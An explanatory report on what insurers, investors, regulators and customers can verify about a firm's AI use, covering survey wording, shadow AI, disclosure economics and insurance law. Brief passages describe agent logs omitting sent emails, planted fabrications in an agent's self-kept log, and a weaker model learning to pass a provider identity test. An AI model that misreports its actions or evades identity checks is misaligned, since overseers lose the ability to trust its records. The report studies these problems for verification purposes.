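# What outside parties can verifiably learn about a firm's AI deployment

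## Who asks firms about their AI, and why the answers may be wrong

AI disclosure means telling parties outside a firm which artificial intelligence systems the firm uses, for what purpose and under what controls. Insurers need this information to price a policy, investors to value the company, and regulators to decide which rules apply. Business customers need it before they hand over data, and public buyers before they sign a contract. Few of these parties can inspect the firm themselves, so they send it questions, and the answers are mostly the firm's own account.

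Most firms that receive such questions are deployers, meaning firms that use an AI system in their own work or products, whether or not they built it. A bank that ranks loan applications with a purchased model is a deployer, and so is a dental practice whose booking software includes a chatbot. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is within a year of the state of the art. By that definition, frontier developers currently include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are also deployers, since their own staff use the models.

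Firms' answers about their AI can have very different backing. If an employee types "our customer-service chatbot never sees card numbers" into a web form, the statement is a self-report, an answer the firm gives about itself with no outside check. If the finance director signs it on a form that makes the director or the firm liable for a false answer, it becomes an attestation. The signature makes lying riskier but adds no evidence, and a misinformed director will sign a false statement in good faith. Verification means checking the statement against evidence the firm does not fully control, as when a customer's engineer gets the model supplier's own logs and searches them for card numbers. An audit is a structured review against a stated standard, carried out by an outside party with access to non-public records.

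Brundage and colleagues similarly define the auditing of frontier developers as "rigorous third-party verification" based on access to non-public information, and contrast it with companies "grading their own homework". Their proposed AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

### The four instruments

An insurer or the client's broker sends the client an insurance application before a policy is sold or renewed. In a small company the owner fills it in. In a large one, a risk manager usually does, with answers from IT and legal. A list of suggested questions on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, is fairly representative: what forms of AI the client uses and where, whether the client built or licensed them, how they handle customer data, what checks the client ran on the vendor, and what liability terms the supplier contracts contain.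 Insurers have reason to ask even when the policy doesn't mention AI, because ordinary professional indemnity cover (which pays when a customer sues over bad work) increasingly includes AI risks. The applicant wants cover at a low premium, but if an answer proves false and material, meaning that the truth would have changed the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or rescind the policy, cancelling it from its start.

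A business customer sends a supplier a vendor due-diligence form, often a long spreadsheet written by the customer's purchasing or security team. The supplier's compliance or sales staff, who want the sale, fill it in, sometimes by pasting answers they gave to earlier customers. A false answer is mainly a contract issue. If the contract incorporates the answers, the customer can terminate it or sue for losses; otherwise, the customer has a weaker case.

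Public bodies ask many of the same questions when they buy, and they have more power to check the answers and punish false ones. A bidder describes its AI in the tender. In a procurement audit, the agency or a government auditor may later demand records and test whether the firm delivered what it described. The contractor's project and legal staff handle the audit, and they want to keep the contract. A false statement can end the contract and bar the firm from future bids. In the United States, a contractor who knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

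Regulatory filings include a listed company's annual report to a securities regulator, an entry in a public register of AI systems, and a report of a serious incident. Lawyers draft many of them, and senior executives often sign them. The firm wants capital from investors and as few obligations as possible from the regulator, and these aims can favor conflicting wording. A firm can be fined for a false filing, and shareholders who bought because of a false statement to investors can also sue.

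### Why the answers go wrong

Firms have reason to talk up their AI to investors and customers. Outright exaggeration is called AI washing, but a true statement can also convey very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms were actively using AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A firm with such limited use and no reported effect can still truthfully tell shareholders that it has adopted AI.

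The same company has reason to tell an insurer or a regulator less about its AI. Reporting more AI on an insurance application may lead to a higher premium or an exclusion. Some regulatory duties apply only to systems that make or shape decisions about people, so a company may benefit from describing a scoring model as a tool that merely assists staff. Understatement is also harder to count than overstatement, because a sceptic can test an exaggerated public claim, while outsiders may learn of an omitted system only after something goes wrong.

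The pressure on a respondent can also reverse over time. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, suggests that when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) first became popular, companies were worried about its security and their representatives may have been reluctant to report using it. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it as a sign of efficiency. Allen does not estimate the size of this effect and calls for more research into whether it is large enough to matter.

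Some firms do not know what AI they use. Staff adopt tools without approval, a practice known as shadow AI, and suppliers add AI features to software the firm already has. An update to a payroll package, for example, can make a firm an AI deployer without anyone there deciding to buy AI.

Surveys of staff AI use are plentiful but imprecise. Lenovo, the computer maker, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers in December 2025 and January 2026. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's oversight, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. In a smaller survey of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance*. The two figures measure different things. In the smaller survey, 52%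 of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of the 76% may have been making up for that lack without breaking any rule. Companies that sell IT equipment or security also fund some of this research, and they benefit from high figures.

Cybernews surveyed more than 1,000 US employees and found that 59% used tools their company had not formally approved. Among executives and senior managers, the share was 93%, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. These are the people most likely to sign attestations, such as those in an insurance application or a filing. The survey is a thin basis for a precise figure, but it casts doubt on the idea that managers are more careful than junior staff.

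Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the disagreement between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, because executives themselves now report high rates of use. That seems right for the question of whether a firm uses AI at all. But an insurer or a customer needs to know which systems the firm uses and what data goes into them, and a single unapproved account that the firm doesn't know about can make its answer false. Official AI inventories, in which organisations list their AI systems with each one's purpose and status, can contain errors for the same reason.

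Respondents can easily admit ignorance in an anonymous survey. Allen reports that about 10 to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" when asked about AI in the last four rounds of the US Census Bureau's business survey in 2025. A supplier who gives that answer on a customer's due-diligence form risks losing the sale, and so has a strong incentive to give a confident yes or no.

### How far the wording moves the number

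The Census Bureau's survey also shows how changing the question affects the results when the firms stay much the same. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million US businesses, split into groups of 200,000, with a new round every two weeks. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025. From September 2023, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, a US economic policy group, the share of firms using AI by that measure rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

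On 17 November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI use "in any of its business functions" instead. The first result under the new wording was 17.3%, a rise of 7.3 percentage points. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which let firms count marketing, administration and finance, functions the old wording had left out. Real growth must explain a little of the rise. Allen puts growth under the old question at 3.9 points over the year to September 2025, and two months at that pace would add about 0.7 of a point. The change in wording therefore probably accounts for around nine-tenths of the rise.

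The size of the jump varied by industry. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 159%, against 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. A manufacturer knows what "producing goods" means and could truthfully leave out the chatbot in the sales office. For other firms the old question was simply unclear. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company, which makes no goods in the ordinary sense, had no obvious way to answer. (Ramp sells corporate cards and spending software.)

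Even the broader question may undercount AI use. The European Union's equivalent survey lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the American figure for early 2025, about 7%, and expected 34%. The reworded American question produced half that. The economists lean towards the explanation that firms recall fewer uses when asked one general question with a few examples than when shown a list of eight technologies, though the European ratio may simply not apply to the United States. They note that the Census Bureau's own supplements, which list more technologies or more business functions, find higher rates. An insurer that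 asks "do you use AI?" may likewise miss uses that a list of specific ones would catch.

Answers can also be wrong because respondents understand "AI" differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* includes predictive analytics, data analytics and voice recognition in its definition. A respondent who has read that page might count a sales forecast as AI, but one who thinks of AI as chatbots would not.

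On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). From 19 October the Census Bureau asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this was formerly AI, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share answering yes hardly moved. It was 24.6% in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%, according to bureau figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The new name affected this share far less than changing what counted as use did. "Do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name is the cause.

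Who answers, and how the researcher counts, can move the result further still. These figures all describe the United States in late 2025:

| What the figure measures | Who or what supplied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (September) | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function (November) | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 17.3% |
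| Workers using generative AI in their job (November) | Individuals, in a household survey | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI (November) | Executives, in an Atlanta Fed survey | 78% |
| Businesses paying for AI (around year-end) | Payment records, from Ramp | 46.6% |

Counting workers instead of firms explains much of the gap between 17.3% and 78%. Companies with 250 or more employees are the heaviest users of AI, and they make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Ramp's figure comes from payment records, so it doesn't depend on survey answers. But those records miss free tools and AI included in existing software, and businesses that use Ramp are not a random sample.

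A firm faces no practical penalty for giving the Census Bureau a wrong answer. The bureau asks only for "voluntary assistance" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*). It may use the replies only to produce statistics and cannot publish them in a way that identifies the business. Insurers and investors never see an individual firm's reply, so they cannot be misled by it and sue. The firm has little to gain from lying either, which suggests that most errors in this survey come from misunderstanding and ignorance. On an insurance application or a vendor form, the respondent also has money at stake and can interpret a vague question in its own favor. In September 2025, a manufacturer whose marketing staff used a chatbot every day could truthfully answer "no" to the Census Bureau's question about AI.

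## What makes an answer about AI use checkable

The manufacturer's "no" was true, but an outsider could have confirmed it only by knowing how the firm read the question and seeing what its staff ran. In general, an outsider can check an answer about AI use if four conditions hold:

- Both sides read its terms alike.
- A record of the fact exists apart from the answer.
- The outsider can get that record.
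- The fact stays true long enough for the check to be useful.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets similar conditions for claims about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. Before anyone looks at evidence, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these.

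Shared terms matter because a respondent can pick a convenient reading and still be truthful, as the manufacturer's answer showed. But making a claim more precise can also make it weaker. Zhao rewrites a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" as a claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The new claim is that each email fell within a permission that named the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. This leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a whole batch, so a customer who read the original sentence may have expected more.

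A record counts as separate if the firm did not write it to support the answer, and it is stronger still if somebody else wrote it. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's own log contains three emails and has a valid digital signature, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The signature authenticates the three entries but cannot show that one is missing. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A tamper-evident chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

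Law will create more of these records. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require AI systems in certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, to allow automatic logging. But as Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records settle a given claim. Customers and insurers also don't gain the right to read a log just because it exists. They usually need a contract clause for that, and should ask for it before they sign.

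Even a well-supported answer can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions from the lightest of their proposed audits have "a short half-life". Age also affects what firms choose to prove. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold an accurate but ageing observation and can pay to have it certified. Only those with fresh observations pay, while the rest stay quiet. Asking about a specific date avoids part of this problem. The answer to "Which model version ran on 1 March?" never changes, though an insurer covering the coming year also wants to know what will run in November.

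### "We do" and "we never"

One genuine record can establish that a firm does use X, such as a supplier's usage log showing activity on the firm's account. "We never use X" covers every employee, device and day, so a firm needs records in which any use would have shown up to support it.

Zhao proves a version of this. Suppose that in one possible world an agent sent only approved emails, and in another it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both worlds. If the claim is that the agent sent only approved emails, "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Refuting the claim is much easier, because a single authenticated email without an approval is enough, provided the list of approvals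 is complete.

Random sampling can show that violations are probably rare, but not that they never happen. Suppose an auditor draws 300 random entries from a complete log and finds no violations. If 1% of the entries were violations, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But for a firm that sends a million emails a year, a rate just under 1% still means almost 10,000 violations. If the log is incomplete, the calculation applies only to the recorded entries.

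An answer that is easy to check isn't necessarily informative. "We use AI" is among the easiest claims to verify, but the survey of executives showed that it can mean very little.

A written policy is easier to verify than daily practice because it is one dated document that an outsider can read in an afternoon. Practice consists of thousands of acts by many people, and most of them leave a weaker trace. In Zhao's email case, the agent's settings included an approval step, but they showed only what the agent could do. The auditor could not settle the claim about March without records of what the agent did. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) therefore pairs documents with tests of practice. For a company's safety framework, the auditor looks for documented cases in which the framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. A framework that never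 changed a decision may have been applied only to easy cases, but the auditor has good reason to ask whether that is so.

### The five test questions

Insurance applications, vendor forms, procurement audits and regulatory filings differ a lot in wording. Five test questions make them comparable:

1. Does AI shape decisions about customers or staff?
2. Which model and version runs?
3. Does a person review each output before it takes effect?
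4. Does anyone train AI on customer data?
5. Was there an AI incident in the past year?

The grades below are rough judgments for a typical deployer that buys its AI from a supplier. They apply to the questions as worded above, with no added definitions.

| Question | Shared terms | Separate record | Outside access | Stays true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
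| Model and version | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Human review of each output | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Training on customer data | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Incident in the past year | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |

**AI in decisions about people.** If a question asks whether AI "shapes" these decisions, the word could cover a system that rejects job applicants automatically or a score that a manager glances at and ignores. A more checkable question is "does any software score, rank or recommend people, and do staff see the result before they decide?" Purchase contracts and stored scores can support a "yes". A "no" claims that this never happens in any department, even among staff who paste CVs into a chatbot on their own accounts. Applicants see only the outcome of the decision.

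**Model and version.** This question has the clearest terms, as long as the answer gives an exact version, not just a product name. Zhao would compare the identifiers in the run records with the documented ones for the model, its tools, and controls such as approval steps. But the deployer may not have those records. Many firms reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several suppliers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements showing silent downgrades and model switches at such services. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), customers and outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and no internal logs, so they have to infer the model from what the interface returns.

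That inference is difficult because a provider can save money by using a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. If that share is 5%, a customer who sends 20 test requests has a 36% chance of never getting a response from the cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in ways that resemble cheating, because they choose settings that change the text and usually don't document them, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers who add their own standing instructions to the model. Its alternative, testing which tools the model chooses in a given situation, detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried. This is promising for customers without access to logs, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work showing that a weaker model can learn to pass an identity test, so a provider determined to cheat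 may adapt.

**Human review of each output.** A firm that answers "yes" is claiming that a person reviewed every output, so one exception refutes it. The answer also depends on what counts as review. In Zhao's case, one of the emails had a confirmation click in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions had none on record for that email. This violated the firm's own policy and made the claim false for the whole month. Better records would still not show what the reviewer understood, though 500 approvals by one employee in ten minutes would suggest that nobody read the outputs.

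Whether a firm's customer data is used for training depends partly on what the two terms cover. "Training" can mean building a new model or adjusting an existing one, and some people would include using the data to test a model. "Customer data" may or may not include records with the names removed. The reassuring answer is "no", which is again a claim that something never happens, and often a claim about the supplier's conduct. The firm can easily produce a contract clause or a screenshot of an account setting, but these are better evidence of policy than of practice. The supplier holds the records of what went into its models. Unlike a true "yes" about past training, a "no" can go out of date when the supplier changes its terms.

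If a question about AI incidents in the past year doesn't define "incident", one firm will count only lawsuits and another will count every wrong price its chatbot quoted. If the asker specifies "any AI output that led to a complaint, a refund or a correction", the firm knows what to search for, and outsiders wrote some of the evidence, such as complaint letters and court papers. The period is fixed, so the true answer can't change, although the firm may discover an incident late. The asker learns very little from a "no" if the firm keeps no incident log.

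### How much a "yes" is worth

An answer is useful to the asker to the extent that firms are less likely to give it when it is false than when it is true. All the numbers in this and later calculations are invented.

Suppose half of firms have a complete AI inventory and all of those firms say so when asked, while 60% of the other firms falsely say they have one. Out of 100 firms, 50 say "yes" truthfully and 30 say it falsely, so the chance that a "yes" is true is 50/80, or 62.5%. Without an answer, the asker would have put the chance at 50%. The 62.5% figure is the same whether the 30 firms lied or were mistaken.

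Now suppose each firm must back its "yes" with evidence, for example by matching the inventory against a year of software payments, and only 10% of the 50 firms without a complete inventory could fake this. There would then be 50 true "yes" answers and 5 false ones, so a firm that answers "yes" would have a 91% chance of having a complete inventory.

A firm with a complete inventory was at first 1.67 times as likely to say "yes" as one without (100% against 60%), and with evidence it is 10 times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so the result also depends on how common complete inventories are. If only 20% of firms had one, the chance that a firm answering "yes" had a complete inventory would be 29% without evidence and 71% with it.

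Demanding evidence can also exclude honest firms. If 15 of the 50 firms with complete inventories are too small or disorganised to assemble the evidence, the asker rejects those 15 and accepts 35 firms with complete inventories and 5 without, so 87.5% of the accepted firms have complete inventories.

### What silence can reveal

Some firms leave a question blank, which might itself tell the asker a lot. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and got a higher price. By the same reasoning, a seller who stays silent has an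 empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits the statement, and the seller does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this process unraveling.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. If the buyer can take in only a few of the pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A supplier that sends a "responsible AI" brochure can similarly select the most favorable facts, which is a reason for the customer to choose the questions.

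These results depend on strong assumptions. Grossman's seller knows the truth, and buyers can check any statement afterwards for free. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman notes that the result fails when disclosure is costly. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs what the firm gains by disclosing. For a supplier bidding for a large contract, the cost of naming its model version is probably too small to excuse silence, but the cost of reconstructing a year of human reviews may be large enough.

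The assumption that the firm knows its own AI use fails more often. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who may or may not have information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling stops when the sender might have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose that half of 100 firms had an AI incident last year. Forty of the firms keep no incident log, so they can't tell whether they had one, and half of them did. Of the other 60, the 30 without an incident say so and the 30 with one stay silent. The 40 firms without logs are silent too, so 50 of the 70 silent firms had an incident. A silent firm therefore has a 71% chance of having had an incident, compared with 100% if every firm knew, and this benefits the 30 firms that are hiding one.

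People also seem to be less suspicious of missing information than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. A small company that buys one AI product a year does not get such feedback, unlike an insurer that sees thousands of applications and later claims.

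A firm that doesn't know how its staff use AI causes a bigger problem when it answers anyway than when it leaves the question blank. Both 1981 models assume that every statement is true. But a firm whose staff have unapproved chatbots on their laptops may answer "no" in good faith, and an asker who is suspicious only of blanks will accept it. Grossman sees a benefit in broad disclosure laws when a buyer doesn't know what to ask, but even a duty to disclose everything material can't make a firm disclose facts it has never found.

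Grossman's other suggestion is more useful here. When buyers can't verify quality but can observe a failure, a seller can promise to pay for the failure. A car buyer, for example, can't easily judge how well a factory built the car but can tell when it breaks down. Similarly, a supplier that can't prove human review of each output could agree to cover the customer's loss from any wrong output. The customer would then have to prove only the loss and its cause, and the promise would be expensive for a supplier that skipped reviews.

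### When lying pays, and when checking does

If a firm knows the truth and cares only about money, lying pays on average when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the loss. Suppose a false answer on an insurance application saves the firm $40,000, but the firm loses a $1 million payout if a claim arises (a 5% chance) and the insurer then finds the falsehood (a 60% chance). The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × $1 million, or $30,000, so the firm gains an average of $10,000 by lying.

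A 10% chance of an audit that detects 80% of lies and leads to a $250,000 fine adds 0.1 × 0.8 × $250,000, or $20,000, to the expected loss. If the two losses simply add up, the total is $50,000 and lying no longer pays. Any audit rate above 5% would be enough, because the expected fine only has to exceed the remaining gap of $10,000.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks which reports are worth the cost of a check. One party knows how an uncertain event turned out, and the other can find out only if someone pays for verification. They agree in advance which reports will trigger it. In the best contracts of this kind, the informed party pays a fixed amount without a check when things go well, and is checked only when it reports a result bad enough to justify paying less. Townsend sees this pattern in lenders examining the books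 when a borrower defaults and insurers examining losses above the deductible. In one of Townsend's examples, the parties verify every outcome if checks are free, but if a check would consume the whole payout, they verify nothing and have no reason to insure.

For AI questions, this suggests concentrating checks on the answers that a firm would most like to give falsely. An insurer should check "no, AI does not shape decisions about customers", because that answer lowers the premium, and can mostly accept a "yes". An investor should do the opposite and check a company's boasts about its AI.

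Townsend also shows that random checks can work better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of a check deters lying and most of the checks never have to happen. In the insurance example, if an audit costs $20,000, auditing a random 6% of applicants would cost an average of $1,200 per application and still make lying unprofitable.

But Townsend assumes that the informed party knows the facts and that verification never errs. If an audit misses 20% of lies, a higher audit rate or a larger fine can make up for it. Ignorance is harder to fix, because a firm that gives a false "no" in good faith isn't telling a lie that a fine or an audit could deter, and the audit may be the first time anyone there learns the truth.

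Penalties for honest mistakes might give such a firm a reason to look, but only a weak one. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its "no" is wrong, and that the penalties above apply to mistakes as well as lies. If it finds AI and answers "yes", it avoids an expected loss of $50,000 but gives up the $40,000 saving, so it is $10,000 better off. At a 20% chance, looking is worth $2,000, which is probably far less than a thorough search of a large company's software would cost. Without the audit, looking is worth nothing, since a firm that cares only about money would still answer "no" after finding AI. An insurer that wants these firms to search would do better to ask for the inventory itself, matched against payment records, because few firms could produce that without looking.

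## Insurance applications

Insurers rarely demand that much evidence before they sell a policy. Their longest experience of asking about technology they can't see is in cyber insurance, which has covered losses from hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, asked nine insurers which methods they regularly used to assess an applicant. Eight used application forms and seven telephoned the applicant's IT team. Only three used automatic assessment tools, and one carried out on-site audits.

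A call with the applicant can clear up contradictions in a form if the right person takes part, but one underwriter told Woods that calls were often a waste of time because the applicant's staff didn't have the answers. Competition weakens the checks further. Another underwriter said that when too many insurers are chasing too few clients, people avoid asking questions because "they're desperate to get the revenue in". When several insurers share a large risk, they may all rely on the form the applicant completed for the lead insurer, or get no form at all.

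Insurers use the answers to help set the price. Woods collected 26 pricing schemes that US insurers had filed with regulators, each with a base rate and a set of factors that multiply it. In one scheme, a retailer with $50 million in revenue has a base rate of $5,225. For $1 million of cover with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer multiplies the base rate by 0.95 for the deductible and by 1 for both the limit and the hazard class, which gives a premium of $4,964. A firm in hazard class 4, with a factor of 1.905, would pay $9,456 for the same cover.

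Some insurers also adjust the price for the applicant's security controls. Even a large discount on a $4,964 premium is small compared with $1 million of cover, so a firm gains much more from a false answer if it couldn't otherwise buy the policy.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS) made electronics in Decatur, Illinois, and had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022 it applied to Travelers, a large US insurer, for a cyber policy. By then, most cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for coverage. MFA requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

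In December 2020, hackers broke into ICS with an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack that MFA is meant to prevent. ICS told Travelers about this during the application and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

ICS's chief executive signed both the application and a separate MFA attestation (Health-ISAC, *Hacking Healthcare*, 2022). Travelers said that a person responsible for ICS's network security also signed the application. According to Travelers, ICS stated that it required MFA for employees and third parties who used its email, connected to its network remotely, or had access to its servers and other equipment. Reed Smith (2022) gives the full list.

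The policy took effect on 4 April 2022 with a limit of $1 million. In May, attackers got into an ICS server and launched ransomware. After ICS reported the attack, Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall" and did not use it on the server or any other digital asset. If that is right, most of what ICS had attested was false when the chief executive signed it.

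Travelers denied the claim and sued on 6 July for rescission, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. The court never ruled on that argument. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its start, Insurance Journal reported. They agreed that the policy would not cover anyone for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own costs. They also agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so Travelers could not bring the same suit again.

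Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, had thought Travelers appeared to have a strong case, and ICS's surrender fits that view. But a company of 150 people may give up because it can't afford a long fight with an insurer. Without a ruling, nobody outside the case knows whether the signers lied, misunderstood the questions or relied on what a colleague told them.

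The answers would have been fairly easy to check. The question "Do you require MFA for remote access to email?" has a clear meaning, and the login settings are a record separate from the form. Travelers said it first learned of the gap during its investigation, but watching ICS staff log in to a few systems would probably have revealed it before Travelers sold the policy.

### Which errors can cost a firm its cover

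American rules vary by state. A business must generally answer the insurer's questions truthfully, but it doesn't have to volunteer other facts unless it knows they are important and is deliberately hiding them. An applicant can therefore usually stay silent about AI if the insurer doesn't ask. If an answer is false, some states let the insurer rescind the policy only if the applicant meant to deceive. Illinois law also allows rescission for an honest mistake that materially affects the insurer's acceptance of the risk, so Travelers didn't need to prove that anyone at ICS had lied.

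British businesses have to disclose more, because the Insurance Act 2015 requires them to give the insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk whether or not it asks the right questions. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* quotes the main provisions, which require the firm to disclose every material circumstance that it "knows or ought to know", or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it "would influence the judgement of a prudent insurer" about whether to take the risk and on what terms. A firm that uses software to reject job applicants might therefore have to disclose the software to an insurer that covers discrimination claims, even if the application form doesn't mention AI.

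Under the Act, a firm ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. This standard gives British firms more reason to look for shadow AI than a rule that punished only lies would, but it is less clear how hard they must search for chatbots on employees' own phones.

The British penalties also depend on the type of error. If the firm misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from its start and keep the premium. For other errors, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right information. An insurer that would have refused the risk can still cancel, but must return the premium. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion. For example, an insurer that charged £5,000 but would have charged £8,000 had it known about a chatbot can reduce the payout to five-eighths. It would then pay £250,000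 on a £400,000 claim, whereas an American insurer that successfully rescinds over the same mistake pays nothing.

Insurers' own use of AI may change what British firms have to disclose. A firm does not have to tell an insurer what the insurer already ought to know. Browne Jacobson suggests that if underwriting software routinely searches company filings, news and social media, an insurer may struggle to claim it didn't know what the software would have found. The insurer might then be treated as knowing about a chatbot on the firm's public website. The courts have not yet decided this.

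An insurer can also refuse a claim without proving that any answer was false when the firm gave it. Cottage Health, which ran a network of hospitals, had a data breach in 2013 that exposed thousands of patients' medical information. It paid $4.125 million to settle a proposed class action. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued to avoid paying for any of this, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Columbia alleged that Cottage had given false answers in a "Risk Control Self Assessment" about replacing factory default settings, installing security patches and checking its security supplier. Columbia argued that it could void the policy even if Cottage had only been careless.

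Columbia also relied on an exclusion for losses caused by failing "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". Wording like this requires the firm to maintain the controls it described in its application for the whole policy period. Suppose a retailer writes in January that staff review every refund its chatbot offers, but the staff fall behind in June and stop. In July, the chatbot grants a large refund by mistake. The insurer can't rescind the policy over the January answer, because it was true, but it can still refuse this claim under the exclusion.

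A federal court dismissed the Cottage suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or a similar process first, so the suit did not establish what such wording means.

The Covington lawyers, who represent policyholders, warn of "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer searches an application for errors only after a claim arrives. They object that the insurer may find innocent errors that had nothing to do with the loss. The practice saves insurers money because most clients never make a large claim, and Townsend's model of costly checks also supports checking when someone reports a loss. But a firm that unknowingly gave a wrong answer learns of the mistake only when it needs the money. Until then, the insurer also prices its policies using answers that may be wrong.

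### How much the forms tell insurers

Early cyber insurance forms left out some basic questions. In *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017) compared the questions on 24 forms from British and American insurers and brokers, written between 2008 and 2016, with two widely used lists of security measures. Twenty-three forms had a question about malware protection. None contained the word "inventory", although one of the lists ranks inventories of devices and software as its first and second priorities.

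The forms also tended to cover whether a measure existed rather than how well it worked. Fourteen had a question about automatic backups, but only five had one about whether the firm tested restoring its data. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers may have asked for technical details later, in interviews. They also cite a survey in which the difficulty of applying ranked second among obstacles to selling cyber insurance, which gives insurers a reason to keep forms short. These forms are at least ten years old and are weak evidence of what insurers ask today, but an AI form without a question about an inventory would repeat the same omission.

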